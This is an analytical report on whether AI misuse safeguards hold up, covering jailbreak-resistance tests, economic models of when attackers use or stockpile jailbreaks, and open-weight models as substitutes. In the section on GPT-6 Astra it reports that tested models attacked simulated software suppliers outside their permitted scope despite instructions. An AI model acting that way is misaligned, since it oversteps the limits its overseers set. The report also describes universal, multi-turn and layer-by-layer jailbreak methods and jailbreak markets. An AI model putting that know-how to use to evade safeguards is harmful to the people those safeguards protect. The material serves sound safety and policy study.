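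The biology results for Grok and Gemini are less certain. FAR.AI used automated judges to identify harmful answers. Compared with human judgements, the judges wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, and missed a third of those in biology. A few universal jailbreaks may therefore have gone uncounted for the newer models. A jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% if the judges missed a third of its successes, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread evenly across jailbreaks, though, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3.

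Fable 5's cyber result partly reflects a new cybersecurity filter, which Anthropic added when it restored access to the model. FAR.AI tested the model after that, in the week of 13 July. According to F5 (2026), the filter passes suspicious prompts to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the answers FAR.AI scored may have come from Opus 4.8. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for that model either.

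### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who works on these tests, described a rise of at least tenfold in the time needed to evade safeguards. That figure comes from a comparison in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) of two unnamed systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological misuse. Davies also gives two other comparisons.

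| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Company, among recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Type of request, on one model | about 10 minutes for other harms | about 5 hours for biological misuse |

The first contrast is unlikely to be due to luck. If both systems were equally hard to break and search times followed an exponential distribution, the second test would take at least 42 times as long as the first in only 1 case in 43. But AISI probably chose the pair to illustrate progress, and two systems are too few to establish a trend.

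The two times also measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert used an attack that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the effort of inventing it. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the developer blocking known attacks, which is valuable but has to continue.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore weak evidence that nobody can. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them across so many requests and candidates would have cost too much. Adaptive attacks can work where fixed ones no longer do. In February 2026, AISI announced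 an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards off

FAR.AI's July tests came before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, so they cannot show whether safeguards kept up with that generation. AISI has tested Astra, but with safeguards disabled in the two tests described here.

AISI gave three OpenAI models a simulated company network with good defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attacks would be harder in some respects, because nobody was actively defending the test network and a misconfigured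 router gave the models a better start than AISI intended.

So a jailbreak that gave full access to GPT-6 Astra would be worth more to an attacker than one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An earlier AISI test examined whether models would attack simulated software suppliers outside the permitted scope without being asked to. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). This is evidence about misalignment more than misuse. AISI had switched off the relevant filters for the test, but noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such behaviour.

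### Capable models with weak protection

Davies argues that safeguards have improved mainly because companies invested in them, and less because models became smarter. By December 2025, he had not seen the main improvement come from models being intelligent enough to recognise an attack and refuse, though people had once expected this.

His comparison of biological misuse with other harms supports his view. The same model's safeguards took 30 times as long to break for biological misuse as for the other kind of request, so the model's general intelligence cannot explain the difference. Companies have added filters and training specifically for biology, but that spending may not explain the whole difference. AISI points out that a category with fewer innocent uses can be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without turning away legitimate users.

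The leaderboard shows a similar case between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The number of universal biology jailbreaks in the red-teamer's set fell from ten to zero, while the number in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. A general gain in intelligence would probably have brought some improvement in chemistry and explosives too. Better protection aimed at biology is a more plausible explanation, though SpaceXAI's spending is not public and the judges may have missed some biology jailbreaks.

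Greater capability did not by itself protect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, from misuse. In May 2026, FAR.AI reported that attackers with little skill got past the model's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous, less capable DeepSeek model worked on the new one without any changes. FAR.AI also used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful test requests for its leaderboard.

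Newer models can also have weaker safeguards than older ones. When FAR.AI tested whether models would write persuasive material on topics such as radicalisation, the latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied, an improvement on earlier versions. Gemini had become worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without a jailbreak.

Capability may still help defence. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which tested 15 commercial models, reports that the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell by about 45 percentage points when reasoning was switched on in Grok 4.1 Fast and the rest of the test was unchanged. More reasoning when answering therefore seems to help at least one model, which fits the hopeful view that refusing well is a skill. This result doesn't show that a model from the next generation would gain as much.

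### Three things that rose together

A record of jailbreak times over successive models cannot settle how much capability contributes, because companies' spending on safeguards and attackers' tools have grown along with it. Suppose, as a simplification, that the time *T* needed to find a jailbreak obeys

ln *T* = *Aq* + *Bi* − *Cx* + constant

where *q* is capability, *i* is investment in safeguards and *x* is the quality of attackers' tools. *A*, *B* and *C* are the strengths of the three effects. If *q*, *i* and *x* all rise steadily, the record reveals only their combined effect on *T*.

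The published times are compatible with three explanations of AISI's 42-fold increase. Investment could account for all of it. Attackers' tools could have improved enough over the same six months to halve the time needed, in which case safeguards and capability together must have increased it 84-fold. *A* could even be negative, meaning that the newer model was itself easier to jailbreak but better filters more than made up for it.

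The overlap between capability and investment in safeguards is partly deliberate. Developers add protection under their safety frameworks when a model reaches a policy threshold, so the most capable models get the strongest safeguards. Anthropic introduced its special filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent that July. *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strength of both companies' current safeguards to more than a year of work on such layers.

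Comparing many models at a single point in time controls for improvements in attackers' tools, but not for the link between capability and investment in safeguards. AISI tested models with attacks from a public competition and found that scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, explained just under 10% of the variation in models' resistance (*R*² = 0.097). More capable models were somewhat more resistant, but they probably also received more protection, so the benefit of capability alone may be even smaller. It could be larger only if something else made capable models less resistant, such as new abilities that attackers could exploit.

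Differences between the studies may explain why this result seems to conflict with the experiment by Panfilov and colleagues, in which target capability explained 83% of the variance. They used AI attackers, set aside four unusually robust models, and included small models far weaker than the best ones. A relationship that is obvious across a wide range of capability can almost disappear among models of similar capability. The competition used human attackers, whose success may depend less on a model's science scores.

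A cleaner comparison would put the same safety training and filters on a small and a large model from one family. Equally skilled red-teamers would attack both in the same week, without knowing which was which. Any consistent difference in how long the attacks took would come from capability. A second pair with lighter safeguards would show whether the effect depends on how heavily the models are protected. If the larger model took 1.5 times as long to break as the smaller one with light safeguards, but only 0.8 times as long with heavy ones, its own refusals would be stronger but the filters would be less effective at protecting it.

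Howe and colleagues' experiments come close to such a test for small models. Only developers can easily run one on the largest models, because they control the safety training and the filters. Developers could also keep an old model and its safeguards unchanged and attack it again each year. Since the target would be the same, any fall in the time needed to break the safeguards would measure attackers' progress.

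### From the laboratory to the public

The attacks that developers see, in tests or in use, may understate what attackers can do. Some people keep a working jailbreak secret until they need it. Tests also cover only some methods of attack. In Cisco's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 2.2% of cases with a single message and 11.2% with several. For GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. In 2025 FAR.AI attacked layered defences one layer at a time and succeeded on 71% of catastrophic requests, where conventional attacks had always failed.

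The hours experts need to break a model in tests like AISI's are also not a reliable estimate of how long the public will take. A single novice would probably need much longer than an expert, as AISI expects, and might be banned first. But a popular model has very many users, and only one of them has to find a jailbreak and share it.

Suppose an expert needs 7 hours on average to find a jailbreak and a member of the public needs 50 times as long, or 350 hours. If 1,000 people search independently at the same time, and their times follow an exponential distribution, the first success takes 350/1,000 hours on average, or 21 minutes. This estimate is too pessimistic because people try many of the same ideas and because the exponential distribution allows a lucky success within seconds. If finding the jailbreak takes at least three hours of work, a crowd will also need at least three hours. Even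 so, a safeguard that holds off a small expert team for a working day could fail within days of a public release.

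## When attackers find misuse worth attempting

A red team attacks because it is paid to, so its results don't show how many people would attack on their own account. That number, *N*, depends on people's decisions. A slightly better model gives slightly better answers, and a slightly better jailbreak works slightly more often, but a person either attempts an attack or doesn't. If many people are close to deciding to attack, a small improvement in the model could cause a large increase in attempts. Of the four risk factors, *N* is therefore the most plausible source of a regime change.

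### The entry condition

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, describe the decision with a simple economic model. An attacker spends *C*_A on trying to take something worth *V* and succeeds with probability *p*. More spending by the attacker raises *p*, and more spending by the defender lowers it. The attacker's expected profit is *pV* − *C*_A, so an attack is worthwhile only if

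*p* > *C*_A/*V*

If a fraud would bring in $50,000 and costs $1,000 to attempt, it is worth attempting only if the chance of success exceeds 2%. Spending more does not always make an attempt worthwhile, because it raises the required chance along with the actual one. The result depends on how much each extra dollar raises the chance of success, and Guo and colleagues expect AI to increase that amount by automating work that people now do by hand.

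For someone attacking through a guarded model, *p* is the chance of evading the safeguards, *E*, multiplied by the chance of then succeeding, *H*. The attack is therefore worth attempting if *E* > *C*_A/(*HV*). If *H* is 20% in the fraud example, more than 10% of attempts must evade the safeguards for the attack to be worth attempting, so safeguards that let through 5% deter it. Now suppose a better model doubles both *H* and *V*. The threshold falls to 2.5%, and the same safeguards no longer deter the attack, even though they still let through only 5% of attempts.

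Capability can also reduce *C*_A. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that attackers will need less time, because an AI agent can run the attack unsupervised, and less technical knowledge. It also predicts that they will face less risk of punishment, because AI can disguise the clues investigators use to trace an attack. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners pay for the AI. Safeguards increase *C*_A, because it includes the hours an attacker spends evading them.

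Many attackers would go ahead without AI and will use a model only if it adds enough to be worthwhile. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) models an attacker who has some chance of success by conventional means and faces a fixed cost of adopting AI. While that cost was high, attackers preferred conventional methods. Bono argues that this changed partly because defenders' own investment in AI gave attackers' AI more to undermine, and that the fixed cost is now close to zero. If so, cyberattackers have already passed the threshold for using AI at all. This conclusion is harder to apply to biological weapons, because an attacker still has to pay for a laboratory, however cheap the advice is.

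### Identical attackers and varied ones

Whether entry produces a jump in *N* depends on how much attackers differ. Let *b* = *E* × *H* × *V* be the expected return from one attempt, and suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers whose median cost is $1,000. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of them attack as *b* rises, first when their costs are similar and then when their costs vary widely. Costs follow a lognormal distribution in both cases. About two thirds of attackers have costs within a factor of 1.4 of the median in the first case and within a factor of 4 in the second.

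| Expected return *b* | Attackers, identical costs | Attackers, similar costs | Attackers, widely varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0 | 0 | 159 |
| $500 | 0 | 23 | 309 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| $2,000 | 1,000 | 977 | 691 |
| $4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 841 |

If attackers are identical, they all enter when *b* passes $1,000. If their costs vary widely, they enter gradually, and the early ones give the developer some warning. If their costs are similar but not identical, there is no true jump, but *N* grows more than fortyfold as *b* rises from $500 to $2,000, and a developer who had seen *b* rise only to $500 would have seen at most 23 attackers. A population of distinct groups, such as hobbyists, criminal gangs and intelligence services, would enter in several steps.

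*A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), though written about mobile networks, has a formula for such a population. An attacker of type *t* expects a profit of

ν²Θ²/(2*c*) − *F* − *A*

where ν is the value or capability of that type of attacker, Θ is what existing methods of attack yield against the current defences, *c* is the cost of effort, *F* is the fixed cost of developing an attack and *A* is the expected cost of being identified. Each type has its own ν, *c*, *F* and *A*, so each has its own entry point. Without the fixed costs *F* and *A*, the profit would always be positive and everyone would attack at least a little. Fixed costs are what keep people out altogether, and they also mean that anyone who does enter starts with a substantial effort.

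Stronger defences lower Θ and reduce the number of active attackers without drawing in new ones. But the attackers who remain have more reason to develop an entirely new method, because the old ones now yield so little. A developer that improves its safeguards might therefore see fewer attacks, with a larger share of them using new methods.

Criminal services probably make attackers' costs more similar, because everybody pays the same subscription. Guo and colleagues report that FraudGPT, a chatbot for criminals, sold for $200 a month or $1,700 a year. A Russian security firm, in a count covered in CNews' *Red Security* (2026), found that adverts for packaged AI services on criminal forums tripled in a year and reached 34% of the posts about AI attacks and fraud. Someone who buys a package doesn't need the skill to assemble one, so differences in skill matter less. A single good product could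 therefore turn a gradual rise in attempted misuse into something closer to a jump.

Attackers' motives, however, still vary widely. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) draws on the views of people who work on online safety, who expect easier tools to bring in more attackers. It covers scammers, propagandists, teenagers who use apps to make fake nude images, and communities that trade images of child abuse. The *V* in the entry condition is money for some of these attackers and something else for others, so across misuse as a whole they are more likely to enter gradually. Within a narrow type of crime, such as one kind of fraud, attackers are more alike and a sudden influx is easier to imagine.

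*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate *N* as a function of capability. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing to state espionage, that use the hardest benchmark task an AI can complete to estimate the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Nine human experts made the estimates for one of the models, and a language model playing five experts made them for the other eight.

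No single factor accounted for most of the increase in risk across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected more attempts to raise the risk of arrest. Better AI seems to attract more attackers to some targets than to others. For one type of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), the number of gangs attacking small companies rose with AI capability, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed.

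These estimates don't show whether entry is sudden. The experts considered only five tasks per benchmark, so a jump between two tasks would look the same as a steep slope. They also disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chance of success, and the disagreement grew as the tasks became harder. *N*, which may be the factor most likely to change abruptly, is also among the hardest to forecast. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

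### A defender who moves first

So far the attacker has faced fixed safeguards, but a developer can also choose its safeguards with the attacker's reaction in mind. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

Their model is about defending software that contains AI against many kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and attempts to trick an assistant into leaking private data. It applies to misuse safeguards only by analogy. In the model, harm lasts only until the defender repairs the weakness. That assumption fits a hijacked assistant well, but repairing a filter doesn't stop an attacker from using weapon instructions they have already saved.

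Majumdar and Chavan first consider whether a defender could find and fix every weakness. If the number of weaknesses is finite, a defender who keeps testing will eventually fix them all, as long as repairs work and later updates don't undo them. For example, if there are 10,000 weaknesses and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one, about 1,400 rounds are enough for a 99% chance of having fixed them all. But new abilities can open new ways to attack, as the ability to hold longer conversations has done. The defender can then fix each weakness eventually and still have at least one open every day, so misuse depends on whether anyone finds it worthwhile to look for one.

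The game is a race to find one weakness. The defender moves first and pays for two things: *m*, the rate at which its testers find and fix the weakness before anyone exploits it, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the weakness afterwards. The attacker observes both rates and chooses a search effort *a*. Each unit of effort costs *c*_A and adds *r* to the attacker's rate of discovery. The attacker wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) and then gains *v* per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average. The expected profit is

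(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *c*_A*a*

The very first bit of effort earns *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit and costs *c*_A. Every later bit earns less, so if the first does not pay, none does. The attacker therefore stays away when

*m*μ ≥ θ, where θ = *vr*/*c*_A

The condition depends on the product of the repair and discovery rates, so a defender that repairs twice as fast can manage with half the discovery rate.

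Once θ exceeds *m*μ, the attacker starts searching and wins with probability 1 − √(*m*μ/θ). If defences are only just strong enough to deter an attack, a 10% increase in the model's value to the attacker raises the chance of compromise from zero to 4.7%. Doubling the value raises it to 29%, and quadrupling it to 50%. Even a single attacker therefore has a definite threshold for attacking, but the risk rises steeply from zero there without a jump, because the attacker can begin with a very small effort. With a fixed cost of entry, the risk would jump at the threshold.

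Deterrence may also cost more than it is worth. Majumdar and Chavan find five regimes, depending on the prices of faster discovery and faster repair. Their example starts with both rates at 1 and sets θ = 4 and the defender's loss at 8 per unit of time. The table gives one pair of prices for each regime, with results calculated from their formulas.

| Price of discovery | Price of repair | Defender's best choice | Chance of compromise | Expected time compromised |
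|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Buy nothing extra | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 6 | Faster discovery only | 33% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | Faster repair only | 36% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Some of both | 33% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | any | Enough to deter the attacker | 0% | 0 |

In this example, full deterrence is the best choice if discovery costs at most 1 or repair at most 0.25. More generally, with *L* for the defender's loss per unit of time, it is the best choice whenever the price of discovery is no higher than

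*Lc*_A/(2*vr*)

A more capable model could raise *L* and *v* together, in which case the two effects would cancel out. Better tools for attackers raise *r* or lower *c*_A without changing *L*, so nothing offsets them. In one of the paper's experiments, the defender does best to deter the attacker as long as a unit of search effort costs the attacker at least 0.6. Below that, the defender could still deter the attacker but does better to accept some attacks. At a cost of 0.3, the formulas give a 50% chance of compromise even when the defender spends the optimal amount.

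We should also expect too little deterrence of misuse because most of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon falls on strangers rather than on the company whose model helped cause it. If the developer in the example bore only half the loss, it would pay for deterrence only where discovery cost at most 0.5 or repair at most 0.125. At a discovery cost of 0.8, where the table shows complete deterrence, it would let the attacker continue unless repair cost at most 0.125.

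### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker with a working jailbreak still has to decide when to use it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, argues that some attackers may be saving their best ones for later. Using a jailbreak gives developers a chance to discover and block it, and the next model may be a much more valuable target.

The essay's model has two parameters. The half-life *h* is the time after which an unused jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working. It may stop working because the developer improves its filters, because somebody else finds and reports it, or because it fails on newer models. The doubling time *d* is how long AI takes to double in capability. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what a jailbreak can earn, so that one worth $100 today is worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after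 two. Relative to using the jailbreak now, the expected value of waiting *w* months is

*U*(*w*) = 2^(−*w*/*h*) × (1 + *w*/*d*)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak survives, and the second is its value if it does. Taking the logarithm and setting the derivative to zero gives 1/(*d* + *w*) = ln 2/*h*, so the best wait is

*w*\* = *h*/ln 2 − *d*

or zero if that is negative. For *d*, the essay uses roughly 4.3 months, based on measurements of task length by the research organisation METR. With a half-life of 12 months, the best wait is about 13 months. By then the jailbreak has only a 47% chance of still working, but it is worth four times as much if it does, so patience nearly doubles the expected return.

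Under these assumptions, the wait changes smoothly with the half-life *h*. An attacker acts at once if *h* is below about 3 months, and each month beyond that adds about 1.4 months to the wait.

The result changes completely if the value doubles with every doubling of capability, so that $100 becomes $200, then $400, then $800. The expected value is then

*U*(*w*) = 2^(−*w*/*h*) × 2^(*w*/*d*) = 2^(*w*(1/*d* − 1/*h*))

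This has no peak. It always falls if *h* is below *d*, so the attacker should act at once, and it always rises if *h* is above *d*, so the attacker should wait indefinitely.

| Half-life *h* | Best wait, value grows linearly | Best wait, value grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about a day | none |
| 4.2 months | 1.8 months | none |
| 4.4 months | 2.0 months | no limit |
| 12 months | 13 months | no limit |

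When the half-life rises from 4.2 to 4.4 months, the wait grows by about nine days in the linear version but goes from zero to endless in the exponential version. The attackers, safeguards and pace of AI are the same in both columns, so the sharp threshold comes only from the assumption about how value grows. There is little evidence about which assumption is right. The essay acknowledges that growth could be faster than linear, or that value could level off.

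No real attacker would wait forever, and the gain from waiting can be small. With a half-life of 4.4 months, waiting a year raises the expected return by less than 5%, so even a mildly impatient attacker would act now. An attacker with a 12-month half-life who also values money a year from now at half its present worth behaves as if the half-life were 6 months. In the linear version, this cuts the best wait from 13 months to 4.4 months. In the exponential version, this attacker still waits, but only until capability stops growing or the jailbreak's earnings reach their maximum.

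Competition from rivals also shortens the time an attacker should wait before using a jailbreak. If one rival group searching for the same jailbreak would alone give it a half-life of 60 months, ten such groups would cut the half-life to 6 months and twenty would cut it to 3. With a half-life of 3 months, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak almost immediately, even under the linear version. Attackers therefore have more reason to save obscure jailbreaks than ones that many people are likely to find.

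The value of jailbreaks might also rise suddenly. A jailbreak for a model that almost manages to break into a bank is worth very little, but it becomes valuable when a later model succeeds. People holding jailbreaks with different half-lives and costs could then all choose to act in the same week. Attacks would jump even if the attackers were not alike, because they would all have been waiting for the same event.

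The right half-life is unknown and probably differs by type of misuse. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, biology was the only area to lose universal jailbreaks between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. This suggests that an attacker would have done worse to save a biology jailbreak than one from another area, although the counts do not track individual jailbreaks over time.

The essay compares jailbreaks with zero-day exploits, which attack software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. It cites an estimate that zero-day exploits survive for a median of about five years. With a half-life that long, the linear formula gives a wait of nearly seven years. However, hosted models are easier to repair than most software. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospitals to install a security fix, whereas Anthropic said it could often adjust its filters within 10 days, for every user at once.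 The owner of a stored jailbreak also has to test it occasionally to check that it still works, and each test leaves a record on the developer's servers.

### How calculating are real attackers?

All these models assume that attackers weigh costs against returns, but the entry condition requires the least calculation from them. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) derives the same condition for a population in which more profitable strategies spread. An attack can flourish against a defended target only if the defence's failure rate exceeds the ratio of the attack's cost to its benefit. The condition can hold even if individual criminals are guessing, as long as profitable methods spread and unprofitable ones die out.

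Criminals do seem to compare AI tools by price and effort, though they may not calculate the trade-off formally. CNews' *RED Security* (2026) reports on the same Russian firm's study of more than 700,000 forum adverts between October 2025 and October 2026. Adverts for AI tools for attacks and fraud rose about fivefold, and 22% of them offered jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreak adverts were for DeepSeek, which the firm describes as a cheap and simple target. In research by the security company Bitsight, summarised by Help Net Security, members of some forums rank models by how readily they comply with requests. Buyers of the tool that runs on stolen keys can set a spending limit.

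There is much less evidence of attackers waiting, as the timing model requires. The sellers in the Russian study offer their jailbreaks now, and the firm says that frequent updates to models and their safeguards keep demand high. We would expect this if most jailbreaks stop working quickly and their owners know it. Bitsight found that talk of jailbreaks on 16 forums grew by roughly three quarters between February and August 2026. ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*, a Finnish report on research by the security company Check Point, describes a ransomware criminal who used Anthropic's coding tool against at least six organisations and tried again straight away when the model refused.

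Forums and developers' reports of disrupted operations are unlikely to reveal secret stockpiles, though. A group saving a jailbreak for a future model would have no reason to advertise it, and a developer cannot disrupt an operation that has not started. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* considers it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling, but gives this as an opinion, without data. It also suggests that some skilled attackers have not yet bothered with jailbreaks because today's models are too weak for their purposes. These attackers would be just as hard to detect, and a capable enough model would prompt them to start looking for jailbreaks rather than to use one they already had.

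Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how hard the available evidence is to interpret. It describes notable operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware sellers, political activists and others that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), none involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Attackers may have been saving their best methods, or the safeguards on those models may have deterred them. The company may also have missed some attacks, or there may not have been enough time, since Claude Fable 5 came out only in June.

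Developers could themselves look for signs that attackers are stockpiling jailbreaks. When a new jailbreak appears soon after the release of a much more capable model, the developer can test it on its older models. If it works on models from a year earlier but nobody ever used it on them, someone may have been holding it back. One such case would prove little, because the attacker might have only just found the jailbreak. A cluster of cases after every major release would be harder to explain unless attackers were saving jailbreaks for more capable models.

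## Less guarded models as a substitute

An attacker who can't get past one model's safeguards can try another model. Criminals already seem to do this, judging by forum adverts for DeepSeek jailbreaks. Safeguards on one model can therefore deny attackers only the advantage that model has over the best unguarded alternative.

Let *H*₁ be the chance that an attacker causes harm with a guarded model after evading its safeguards, and *H*₀ the chance with the best unguarded model. An attacker who tries the guarded model first and falls back on the other succeeds with probability

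*E* × *H*₁ + (1 − *E*) × *H*₀

Suppose *H*₁ is 10% and *H*₀ is 6%. Safeguards that let through one attempt in 20 reduce the attacker's chance of success from 10% to 6.2%, and perfect ones reduce it to 6%. Once the unguarded model matches the guarded one, *H*₀ equals *H*₁ and *E* makes no difference. Even before that, the attacker may not bother with the guarded model. Trying it first adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth $2,000 if the prize is $1 million.

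Someone blocked by one model's safeguards may turn to another company's hosted model. FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak for some of these models at a few hundred dollars. The company hosting a model can repair its safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Safeguards on the best closed models (those that only the developer can run) can therefore protect people only until open-weight models reach the same capability.

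### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its researchers took the best open model available each day and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not yet significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it wins at least 5% of comparisons on resampled data. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

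The difference in scores implies a similar lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lag is about seven months. These estimates may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, but that matters less for misuse, since attackers can't ordinarily use those models either.

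AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025.

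That narrowing may not continue. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and its results don't show how soon open models will match them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026), puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their estimates don't show that the lag has grown.

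Once an open model has caught up, it may also be cheaper. At advertised prices, AISI's long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. The open models' built-in safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

### What a perfect safeguard buys

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. Defenders start preparing in January. Misuse of this ability costs society $100 million a month before they are prepared and $20 million a month afterward. The table gives the total harm over two years for different preparation times. All the numbers are invented.

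| Months needed to prepare | No safeguards | Safeguards that stop 95% of the harm | Safeguards that never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $720 million | $378 million | $360 million |
| 6 | $960 million | $390 million | $360 million |
| 12 | $1,440 million | $870 million | $840 million |
| Never prepared | $2,400 million | $1,830 million | $1,800 million |

Making the safeguards perfect saves at most $30 million, because they matter only during the first six months. Cutting the preparation time from twelve months to six saves $480 million. Perfect safeguards prevent half or more of the two-year total if defenders are ready within the lag, but only a quarter if defenders never prepare, a share that shrinks as the period gets longer. If some group is determined to cause a single catastrophe, a delay without preparation may only postpone it.

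The failure threshold here is the date when an open model reaches the dangerous capability. After that, the closed model's safeguards no longer protect against misuse, whether they stop 95% of attempts or all of them. Stronger safeguards reduce the harm before that date but do not change it. A better closed model does not necessarily bring the date closer, although people can speed up the progress of open models by training them on a closed model's answers, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did.

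Safeguards on the newest closed models can stay useful indefinitely, because those models keep gaining abilities that open ones lack. The protection against misuse of any particular ability lasts only until open models gain that ability too.

The date also depends on what the developers of open models decide to publish. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that Z.ai was giving only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By mid-October Epoch AI was listing it as the leading open-weight model, so any delay was short. Every developer would have to withhold models with a dangerous ability permanently to keep that ability's date from arriving, because a single release is enough to bring it about.

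### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model's weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) bases a cost-benefit model on this observation. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may be able to steal weights, copy a hosted model by training on its answers, or use a foreign model. Many defenders, such as small organisations and volunteer software maintainers, have fewer options, and opportunistic attackers, who misuse whatever is easy to get, have hardly any.

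Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Immediate release would give it the model for certain. Compared with withholding, release therefore adds

*u* × e^(−λ*t*)

to the group's expected capability at time *t*, where *u* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. One year on, release has added 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. For opportunists, whose λ is close to zero, it has added nearly all of it.

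Whether release is better overall depends partly on how fast sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. In a simplified version of the model, let θ be the net loss from release if they had no other route, divided by the harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. With a discount rate ρ, release becomes better than controlled access when their rate exceeds

λ\* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year and θ = 0.8, λ\* is 1.4 a year, so release is better if sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute within about 8.6 months on average. This is again a threshold in time, but it may not exist. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, θ is 1 or more and controlled access is always better. If the other benefits of release are large enough, θ is zero or less and release is always better.

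Commey compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, first with baseline inputs and then with 2,048 other combinations.

| Policy | Net welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

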